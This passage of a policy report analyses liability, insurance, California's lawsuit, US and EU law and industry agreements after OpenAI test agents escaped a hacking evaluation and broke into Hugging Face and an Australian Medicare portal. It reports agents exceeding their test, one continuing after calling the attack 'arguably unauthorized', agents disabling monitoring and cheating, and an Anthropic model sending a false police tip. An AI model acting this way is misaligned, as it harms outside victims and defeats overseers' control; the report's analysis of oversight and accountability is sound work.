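The cost of the break-in is hard to estimate. A Reuters story, published in Claims Journal as *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), describes this and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta as causing no reported damage. But days of emergency work cost money even if nobody publishes the amount. For comparison, Claims Journal reported in July that the average data breach cost a record $5 million. OpenAI mentions no payment to Hugging Face in its account, although the companies could have settled privately.

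If Hugging Face had cyber insurance, that policy would be the most likely to pay. An outsider had entered its systems with stolen credentials, which is the kind of event such policies were written to cover. They usually cover investigation, recovery and lost income, minus the deductible. The insurer could then sue OpenAI to recover what it paid, a right called subrogation. An ordinary cyber policy can therefore shift the cost to the developer, but only if the insurer can prove that the developer is liable.

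OpenAI's own insurance fits the incident less well. As in the PocketOS incident, general liability insurance would probably pay nothing for harm to data and systems. Professional liability insurance covers claims by the policyholder's clients, but here OpenAI was the customer. A cyber policy might cover Hugging Face's claim if the policy includes harm that spreads from the policyholder's systems to others. It might also pay for OpenAI's investigation, but probably not for the cost of delaying training, which OpenAI chose to do.

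### Attacker, employee or faulty product

OpenAI's insurance coverage could depend on how its agents are classified. Insurance policies and liability law have categories for attackers, employees and products, but the agents fit none of them well.

| Category | Why it fits | Why it doesn't | Problem for OpenAI's insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The agents entered systems without permission | OpenAI built and launched them | The policy may cover only attacks by outsiders |
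| Employee | They were doing work that OpenAI had assigned | They are not legal persons | The policy may exclude deliberate wrongdoing |
| Faulty product | They did things their maker did not intend | OpenAI had not sold the main model | Product cover usually applies to goods already supplied to others |

An employer usually has to pay for harm that employees cause while doing their job, but not for harm they cause on a venture of their own. As KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but not to leave the test. One side's lawyer could use that description to argue that the models were doing their job, and the other side's could use it to argue that they were on a venture of their own.

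One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others refused to take part. Such a note from a human employee would be strong evidence of intent, and an insurer might cite the agent's note to refuse a claim on the grounds that the wrongdoing was deliberate. OpenAI could reply that only the intentions of its managers and staff count, and that none of them ordered the attack.

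The category should matter much less for Hugging Face's insurer. The agents were outsiders to Hugging Face under any category, so the only obvious difficulty would be a policy that defines an attacker as a person.

### Insurers review their cyber policies

By late August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies, Reuters reported after speaking to analysts and eight executives. Ryan Kratz of MSIG USA said insurers would have to keep reviewing the wording as AI becomes able to carry out attacks on its own. QBE said its cyber policies still cover the loss if an event involving AI leads to a conventional cyber incident. A Beazley spokesperson said customers want broad cyber policies to include AI risks, and that the company was developing new cover.

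QBE's approach would help a victim like Hugging Face. But as with PocketOS, it is unclear whether a company is covered when its own agent causes the loss using valid access. Reuters gives the example of an agent that a company lets into its network to fix security flaws, but that then exploits one and exposes private data. If an agent makes a costly decision while working as designed, some insurers may call it a "non-cyber event", which could leave the customer without cover under its cyber policy.

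Most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, unlike many sellers of general business insurance. But some were discussing exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many companies. The changes executives described mostly concern which events count as cyber incidents. These changes could determine who pays for a future attack without requiring developers to monitor their agents more closely.

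### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The state makes two main claims, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*:

- OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable danger or interference that affects the public at large, by testing dangerous models without enough safeguards and monitoring.
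- OpenAI gave its users and the wider public a misleading picture of how it tests its models, in violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the testing environment was flawed. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted documents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

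California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from those practices, return money that people and organisations lost, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. In early December the case was less than three weeks old. California normally gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so a ruling on the main claims was still far off.

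The defence that other labs have the same problem could help OpenAI in a negligence case, since courts often judge a company by the practice of its industry. It would be less persuasive here because OpenAI already had a suitable precaution, monitoring agents' reasoning, which it used for most of its internal coding agents but not for those in this test. OpenAI has also admitted that it should have acted sooner on early warning signs. The state's difficulty with its nuisance claim is showing that break-ins at particular organisations endangered the public as a whole.

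The size of the penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it instead counted each person OpenAI had misled, and there were a million of them, the penalties would total $2.5 billion. Section 533.5 of California's Insurance Code prevents insurers from paying penalties or restitution when the attorney general sues under the Unfair Competition Law, so OpenAI would have to pay them itself.

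Hugging Face might recover nothing even if the state won. Restitution under this law normally returns money that the defendant received, whereas Hugging Face spent its money dealing with the attack. It would probably have to sue OpenAI separately, or leave that to its insurer.

### The breach in Australia

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

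Hugging Face found its intruder within days and learned who was responsible about a week after the attack peaked. The Australian government went about three months without knowing there had been a breach, so during that time it could not replace exposed credentials, look for further damage or make an insurance claim.

Liability gives a developer very little reason to prevent a breach like this one. If the breach did little direct harm, the developer owes little compensation, even though an agent that can enter a government health portal might do serious harm on another occasion. A victim also cannot sue over a breach it doesn't know about.

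### Was the expected cost large enough to matter?

If OpenAI had known that its tests carried a 10% chance of a break-in for which it would owe $5 million, the expected cost would have been $500,000. If delaying its main training work cost $100 million a month, avoiding that expected cost would justify a delay of less than four hours. Even if the break-in had been certain, avoiding the $5 million would justify a delay of only a day and a half.

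The calculation changes somewhat if it includes worse outcomes. Forlini raises the possibility of an attack on a bank or a hospital. If one break-in in 20 caused $2 billion of harm and OpenAI expected to pay for all of it, the expected cost would rise by $10 million, enough to justify another three days of delay. These figures are invented, but they suggest that ordinary compensation would rarely persuade a leading developer to slow down.

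A cheaper precaution was to extend OpenAI's existing monitoring system to these tests, which might well have cost less than $500,000. OpenAI also had its own reasons to do this, because the agents broke into its research systems and the response delayed its training. Those losses were probably much larger than Hugging Face's, so the failure to monitor the tests looks more like an oversight than a decision to save money. If the risk of such losses did not lead OpenAI to monitor the tests, a few million dollars of extra liability probably would not have either.

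An insurer might have noticed the oversight by asking which agents ran without monitoring. But OpenAI can absorb a $5 million loss without insurance, so an insurer would have had little leverage over it. A certificate such as AIUC-1 would not have helped much, because companies use it for agents they sell, and most of these agents ran on an unreleased model.

A shared incident database might have given some warning. The complaint lists earlier cases at RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Each victim saw only its own incident, but an insurer or public agency with records of all the incidents might have seen a pattern, provided the victims knew they were dealing with OpenAI's agents.

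### What monitoring and a reporting duty would have added

OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That would have been enough time to stop the test. The estimate is probably optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve the system. Still, even a weaker monitor would have had thousands of messages about cheating to detect.

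OpenAI also found that the safeguards in its public products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using all of them would partly defeat the purpose of the test, which is meant to show what a model can do without them. Monitoring avoids this problem because it can leave the agent's behaviour unchanged until someone needs to stop it. Letting an agent report that a task is impossible and stop is another inexpensive improvement, and OpenAI is now training its models to do this.

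An OpenAI team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not understand the significance of those signs. The 30-minute rule addresses this weakness, since an alert is useful only if someone acts on it.

OpenAI now requires monitoring in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. A legal rule could have required this earlier and could extend it to other developers. California already had some influence over OpenAI. In October 2025, Attorney General Bonta had secured concessions on its restructuring, including that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). That commitment does not specify which tests OpenAI must monitor.

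A duty to notify victims would have made the most difference in Australia, though how much depends on when OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach, since it could not have reported the breach before then. Such a duty would have changed little at Hugging Face, because OpenAI came forward within about a day of finding out.

A duty to report near misses to a regulator might have done more to prevent the attack. It could have required OpenAI to explain the unauthorised internet use in late May to someone with no stake in keeping the tests running. The regulator would then have had about six weeks to ask for changes, a short time for an agency that may have few experts. Lawmakers have written bills in response to the attack.

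The suit may discourage voluntary disclosure. Bonta cites OpenAI's own publications as evidence, including its October report that agents had disabled its monitoring, so other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. Wijk and colleagues worried that their own report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigators. They say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If the law required both, developers could not avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet, and investigators would not have to worry about being invited back.

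## Liability laws and safety rules in the United States and the European Union

California considered both liability and disclosure rules for the largest AI developers before the break-in at Hugging Face. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have exposed a developer to heavy penalties and damages after a disaster, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report the worst incidents. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, State Senator Scott Wiener called the earlier bill "more of a liability-focused bill" and said SB 53 focuses more on transparency.

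### What the two California bills asked of developers

SB 1047 targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

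The bill would have required the developer to report an incident within 72 hours. The attorney general could then have sued for damages and for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. Victims would have gained no new right to sue. The bill therefore combined safety rules with liability to the state, although most of the public argument was about liability.

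SB 53 keeps the safety plan but lets each developer decide what to put in it. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish its plan, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, even if the incident kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This cap applies only to penalties under SB 53, so victims can still sue for full compensation.

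For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is what isolating a company's agents cost each year in the earlier example. A developer that promised isolation in its published plan and then skipped it for a year would save at least as much as the penalty for one violation. It could also avoid the penalty by promising less, though customers and journalists might notice.

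California's SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the attack. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. When the state later sued OpenAI, it relied mainly on older laws about public nuisance and unfair competition.

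Schwarcz and Wolff think California was wise to choose disclosure, because they expect insurers to respond to greater liability with lawyers and symbolic safeguards. But a reporting law that excludes break-ins in which no one is injured will miss many of the incidents that insurers and regulators would want to study. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that also combine transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

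### The Trump administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules and argues that existing law is enough. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

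On 9 October the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Anthropic had just revealed that its models sent a false tip to the police during testing. The demand appears much broader than SB 53, since it is not limited to incidents that injure someone. But *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes the possible consequences as unspecified. A developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident therefore can't know what the task force would do, although it can look up the penalty under SB 53.

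Existing law also has gaps. The main US federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally break into computers. That intent is hard to prove if an agent broke in by itself and nobody at the developer wanted it to. Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

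Victims can still sue for negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September that judge-made law is flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). But courts have few precedents for deciding how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the company that gave the agent its instructions. Settling these points may take years of cases, and until then neither company can predict its share of the damages.

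Ohm did not think existing law was enough. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested letting consumers sue under the hacking law when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when such an attack causes death or serious physical injury. Neither the PocketOS deletion nor the Hugging Face break-in would meet that condition for strict liability.

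### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill these gaps.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard | Who could act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Recklessness or lack of reasonable limits, depending on the account | Prosecutors, and claimants in civil cases | Announced 1 October 2026, not law |
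| CLAIM Act | Developers | Liable even if they took reasonable care | People harmed by an agent | Discussion draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Product liability, including strict liability | Individuals and state attorneys general, among others | Introduced September 2025, not law |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, are behind the first proposal. Roll Call reported that Hawley planned to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and to include criminal penalties. Stanciuc, writing after the announcement, says a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills.

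This difference could decide a case. A developer is reckless if it knows about a serious danger and ignores it, but it can be negligent without noticing the danger. OpenAI has admitted that it should have acted sooner on early warnings, which would help a victim show negligence. To show recklessness, the victim would probably have to prove that someone at OpenAI understood those warnings and carried on anyway. The leaders who handled the July security incident apparently did not understand them.

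Sources also differ on the bill's status. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, announces the legislation, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes it as introduced.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released the draft Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Under strict liability of this kind, a victim like Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI's monitoring was unreasonable, but it would still have to prove that the agents caused its costs.

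The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products, so developers could face claims for defective design or failure to warn. A deployer that modified or misused a system could also be liable, but Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that the deployer could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer is available and solvent. This moves the cost to the company more likely to be able to pay. It also weakens the deployer's incentive to restrict an agent's access, even though the developer often cannot restrict that access itself.

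Other proposals would set rules in advance. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and undergo outside audits, according to a guide published in June (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). In September, Senate leaders were negotiating a separate bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, let the government block the release of an unsafe model, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

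Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Trahan plans to pursue liability legislation in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) says such bills are unlikely to become law while Trump is president. Congress could override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or Democrats could attach the measures to a bill that Congress has to pass every year.

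### Two European directives, one withdrawn

The European Union planned two liability laws for AI but dropped one, the AI Liability Directive. (A directive is an EU law that each member country puts into effect through its own legislation.) The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sue under national negligence laws. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a company's fault caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement among governments.

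The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member countries to adopt it. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects caused by their own updates. A company that merely uses an agent is not liable under the directive unless it substantially changes the product.

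A victim has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage of a kind the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
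- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. In most countries it can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could matter a lot for AI, since developers often cannot explain why a model did something.

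The directive's list of losses is much narrower than its list of products. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for business and data used for professional purposes, and only people, not companies, can claim. Financial loss alone does not qualify. If an agent wipes a family's computer, the family can claim the cost of recovering its photographs. The directive would not have covered the accidents at Air Canada, PocketOS or Hugging Face even if they had happened in Europe, because the airline's passenger lost only money, PocketOS lost business data, and Hugging Face is a company.

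### What the EU's AI Act requires in advance

The EU's AI Act is a safety law, and breaching it can lead to a fine even if nobody is harmed. Its duties take effect at different times.

| Date | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few practices, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways |
| 2 August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models must document them; developers of the most powerful must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |
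| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as medical devices |

EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Of the Act's requirements, these are the closest to the controls discussed for agents, because they include keeping logs and designing the system so that a person can oversee and stop it.

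The EU can impose far larger fines than California. It can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million.

But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product's release. It probably would not have applied to the test that OpenAI's agents escaped from, because an unreleased model drove most of the attack. SB 53 is stronger here because it requires a developer's safety plan to address catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of models.

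### One wrong transfer under three liability rules

Suppose a small debt-collection company uses an AI agent to collect overdue payments. The agent confuses a woman with a debtor of the same name, takes $20,000 from her bank account and sends it to an untraceable overseas account. Without the money, she cannot finish buying a flat and loses a $5,000 deposit. Banks often have to refund unauthorised payments, but her bank refuses because the collector's records seem to show that she agreed to this one.

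Under negligence law, she has to prove that the collector or the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. She could argue that the collector should have checked her identity or had a person approve large payments. The best evidence is in the agent's logs, but in the United States she can usually obtain them only after filing a lawsuit, and hiring an expert to interpret them could cost more than she lost. Many American courts also refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases between strangers. She may have other claims for the wrongful taking of her money, some of which do not require proof of carelessness, but she can recover only as much as the collector can pay.

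Under a strict liability law, she would not have to prove carelessness, only that the agent took her money and that the company she is suing is responsible for the agent. This helps only if the law covers financial loss, which ordinary American product liability mostly doesn't. How much she recovers also depends on which company is liable. If the collector has $10,000 in assets and no insurance for AI errors, she would recover at most $10,000 of her $25,000 from it. Under a law like the CLAIM Act, she could sue the developer, which is probably able to pay.

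She could not recover the $20,000 under the EU's revised directive, because her loss is purely financial. She could claim that the theft caused a diagnosed psychological illness, but that would not bring back the money. No data was corrupted either, since the bank's records accurately show the transfer.

| Rule | What she must prove | The $20,000 | The $5,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care, and that it caused the loss | Uncertain, as many courts reject purely financial claims by strangers | Less likely, because the loss is more remote |
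| Strict liability that covers financial loss | That the agent caused the loss | Yes, if the liable company can pay | Only if a court finds the link close enough |
| EU Product Liability Directive | A defect, damage of a covered kind, and the link between them | No | No |

In Europe she would have to rely on national law, which varies by country. French courts can award compensation for financial loss caused by someone's fault, but Germany's general negligence rule mostly does not cover such loss. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive was meant for claims like hers, but it might not have helped much. Its disclosure rules would have applied only to high-risk systems, and debt collection is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. For other systems, a court would have presumed the causal link only if she could show that proving it was excessively difficult.

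The same gap affects prevention, because the AI Act's human oversight requirement might have stopped the transfer but doesn't apply to this agent. A transfer limit, or a check that the account belonged to the right person, would have prevented or reduced the loss at little cost under any of these legal systems.

### The case for liability

Weil and Arnold favour liability partly because it requires less foresight from the state than safety rules do. A regulator has to know which precautions work before writing a rule, whereas a court imposing strict liability only has to determine who caused the harm and how much it cost. Under liability, companies can also change their precautions as soon as they learn of better ones, without waiting for an agency to amend a rule.

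EU lawmakers had to list the AI Act's high-risk uses years in advance, and the list may not include an agent that can empty bank accounts. A liability law that covered financial loss would apply to that agent even if nobody had predicted it.

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out the conditions that favour liability and those that favour safety rules. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than the state does, and when it costs less to hold lawsuits after the few accidents than to supervise everybody. Rules work better when companies could not pay for the harm or could escape a lawsuit. Developers know more about their agents than regulators do, but small deployers often cannot pay and victims often cannot prove their cases, so AI agents meet some of the conditions for both approaches.

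### The case against relying on it

Liability applies only after harm has occurred. This is tolerable for a mistaken $20,000 payment, which money can put right, but not for an attack on a hospital. Lawsuits also take years, so a developer could release several new models before a court decides whether its precautions for the first one were reasonable.

When harm is hard to prove, victims recover less and companies have less incentive to prevent it. In the first example, isolation cost $1 million a year and saved a solvent company $2 million in expected liability, assuming victims always recovered their losses. If they recovered only 40% of them, isolation would save $800,000 and the company would not pay for it. Isolation would be worthwhile only if victims recovered at least half. With AI agents, a victim may not know that an agent was involved, as in the months before Australia learned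 of the Medicare breach, or may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer.

Safety rules avoid this problem because a regulator can act without a victim, though it still has to find the breach. Rules about evidence could also make lawsuits easier. If the law required every company that uses a payments agent to keep secure logs and tell people when money goes astray, the woman in the example would learn what had happened and have evidence to show a court. She would still need a law that covered her loss.

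The EU directive links the two approaches more directly, because courts presume that a product was defective if it broke a relevant safety rule. A manufacturer that ignores the rule risks both a fine and a lawsuit that is easier for the injured person to win. But the presumption applies only where a safety rule exists, and most of the AI Act's detailed rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

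### Paying for the same loss twice

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, objects to strict liability for a different reason. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, he argues that the many scholars who favour it for AI have overlooked the cost of insurance. Those scholars favour it because victims can rarely prove carelessness or a defect in a system that nobody can fully explain.

Suppose a company's delivery robot injures someone and health insurance pays the $10,000 hospital bill. If the victim can also claim $10,000 from the company, the company's liability insurer pays for the same bill, and the company passes the cost of that insurance on to its customers. People then pay for two policies that cover the same loss. Health insurers can often reclaim the money from the victim's award, which avoids a double payment but adds the cost of a legal dispute.

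Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might make products safer than negligence does, but the extra safety may not be worth the price. If strict liability prevents $5 million of injuries a year but adds $8 million to the cost of insuring people, those it is meant to protect are $3 million worse off.

This argument is strongest for physical injuries in places where most people have health insurance. It is much weaker for many of the losses that agents cause, because few people have a policy that pays when a stranger's software takes their money, and most small businesses have no cyber insurance. Strict liability would often be the only cover these victims have, rather than an addition to their own insurance.

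Liability affects how careful companies are even when somebody else covers the victim's loss. If the woman's bank refunded her $20,000 but could not get it back from the collector or the developer, neither company would have a financial reason to add the missing identity check. Legislators could limit the overlap with victims' own insurance by applying strict liability only to losses that people rarely insure against, such as stolen money and lost business data. Europe's directive does nearly the opposite, since it covers injuries, which health insurance often pays for, but not stolen money or lost business data.

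## Safety agreements among AI developers

AI developers can agree among themselves, without waiting for legislators, to test their models, warn each other about dangers or slow down together. Such agreements provide no compensation, so they are useful only if they prevent harm. The main difficulty is that a company that keeps its promise can lose business to one that doesn't.

### Why a company skips a precaution it wants everyone to take

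Suppose two developers are about to release rival models, and each could first spend a month testing whether its agents stay within their limits. If they release at the same time, each earns $100 million. If only one skips the test, it releases first and takes $40 million of the other's sales. But each untested model might cause a public disaster that drives customers away from the whole industry, a risk that costs each company $30 million on average.

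| Earnings in $ million | B tests | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 110 |
| A skips the test | A 110, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

A earns $10 million more by skipping the test, whether or not B runs it, and the same is true for B. Both therefore skip it and earn $40 million each, although they would have earned $100 million each if both had tested. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test doesn't change these earnings, so each company still has a reason to break it.

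A penalty can change the outcome if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds $10 million. If an inspector would catch one skipped test in four, the penalty has to exceed $40 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which would be too small even if the inspector caught every skipped test.

Verification can work without any penalty if it is fast enough. If B learns immediately that A is skipping the test, B will skip it too, because that earns B $40 million instead of $30 million. A then earns $40 million rather than the $110 million it hoped for. A company that expects this response does better by testing, provided its rival has more than a one in seven chance of finding out in time. A mutual insurer owned by the developers, which Trout favours, could in principle inspect its members and charge careless ones more.

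Liability could solve the same problem without an agreement. If each untested model added more than $10 million to what its developer expected to pay for harm to outsiders, both companies would test. The table leaves out that harm, so even companies that keep their agreement may take less care than the public would want.

The figures are invented, but people inside the industry describe the same pressure. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

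### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit funded by the industry, began work in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members have signed an information-sharing agreement, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* dates to March 2025. It covers:

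- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards
- threats, including who is trying to break into or manipulate models and how
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this has supported their efforts to make models safer. This is evidence that members use the system, but it doesn't show how many attacks or accidents the sharing has prevented.

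Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary, so members can apparently withhold any information they choose. A company has little to lose by sharing a jailbreak that works on everyone's models, but much more to lose by telling five competitors that its own agents have escaped from a test. The system is therefore likely to work better for reporting attacks by outsiders than a member's own failures.

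Companies outside the Forum also need warnings. If OpenAI had told the Forum about the early warning signs in its tests, other developers could have checked their own tests, but the message would not have reached Hugging Face, which is not a member.

Sharing with governments can be just as informal. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might brief an agency on early test results, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. It wants clearer legal protection for companies that do so. Mandatory incident reporting goes further, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* finds that it also has gaps. California officials said SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

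The Open Secure AI Alliance, a much larger group that includes Nvidia, is working on threats to agents specifically. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the alliance announced plans in August 2026 for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 120 members by then. SAFE was still a proposal, so it did not yet oblige members to share anything.

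SAFE has so many members that it could warn far more potential victims than the Forum can, but its size would also make a dangerous finding harder to keep secret. The PocketOS incident involved no attacker, so a common standard for access tokens with narrow permissions would have helped more than either group.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's list (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI.

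The developers made commitments of very different strength.

| Subject | What developers promised | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | To support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when testing is appropriate |
| Shutdown | To have ways of stopping models under their control, including in training and internal use | When a developer must use them |
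| Incident alerts | To take part in information sharing and early warning systems | Which incidents, and how quickly |
| Disclosure | To reveal models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | How much detail |

The shutdown promise is the most useful for agents because it covers unreleased models, such as the main model in the attack on Hugging Face. The testing promise is much weaker. It also has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer could argue that the promise doesn't require it to change anything.

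The governments also agreed that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, and they promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Clearer liability could eventually help victims, but the declaration itself gives them no right to compensation.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. If the signatories delayed a model for testing, companies that had not signed could take their customers, as the company that skips the test does in the example.

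The signatories argue that no government or company can manage these risks alone, so they need to start cooperating. Macron said that AI poses "real risks to our collective security" and that the priorities are better independent evaluation, shared alerts and more accountable developers. Common testing methods would also let governments compare results from different companies, which they need to do before they can agree on limits.

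CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration is too weak. It sets no deadlines and no common level of risk at which developers must stop. The two-company example supports this criticism, because the declaration includes no inspector or penalty. It could still have some indirect effect, because a developer that publicly promises outside testing may find it harder to argue in a negligence case that such testing is unreasonable.

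### Who would check the promises?

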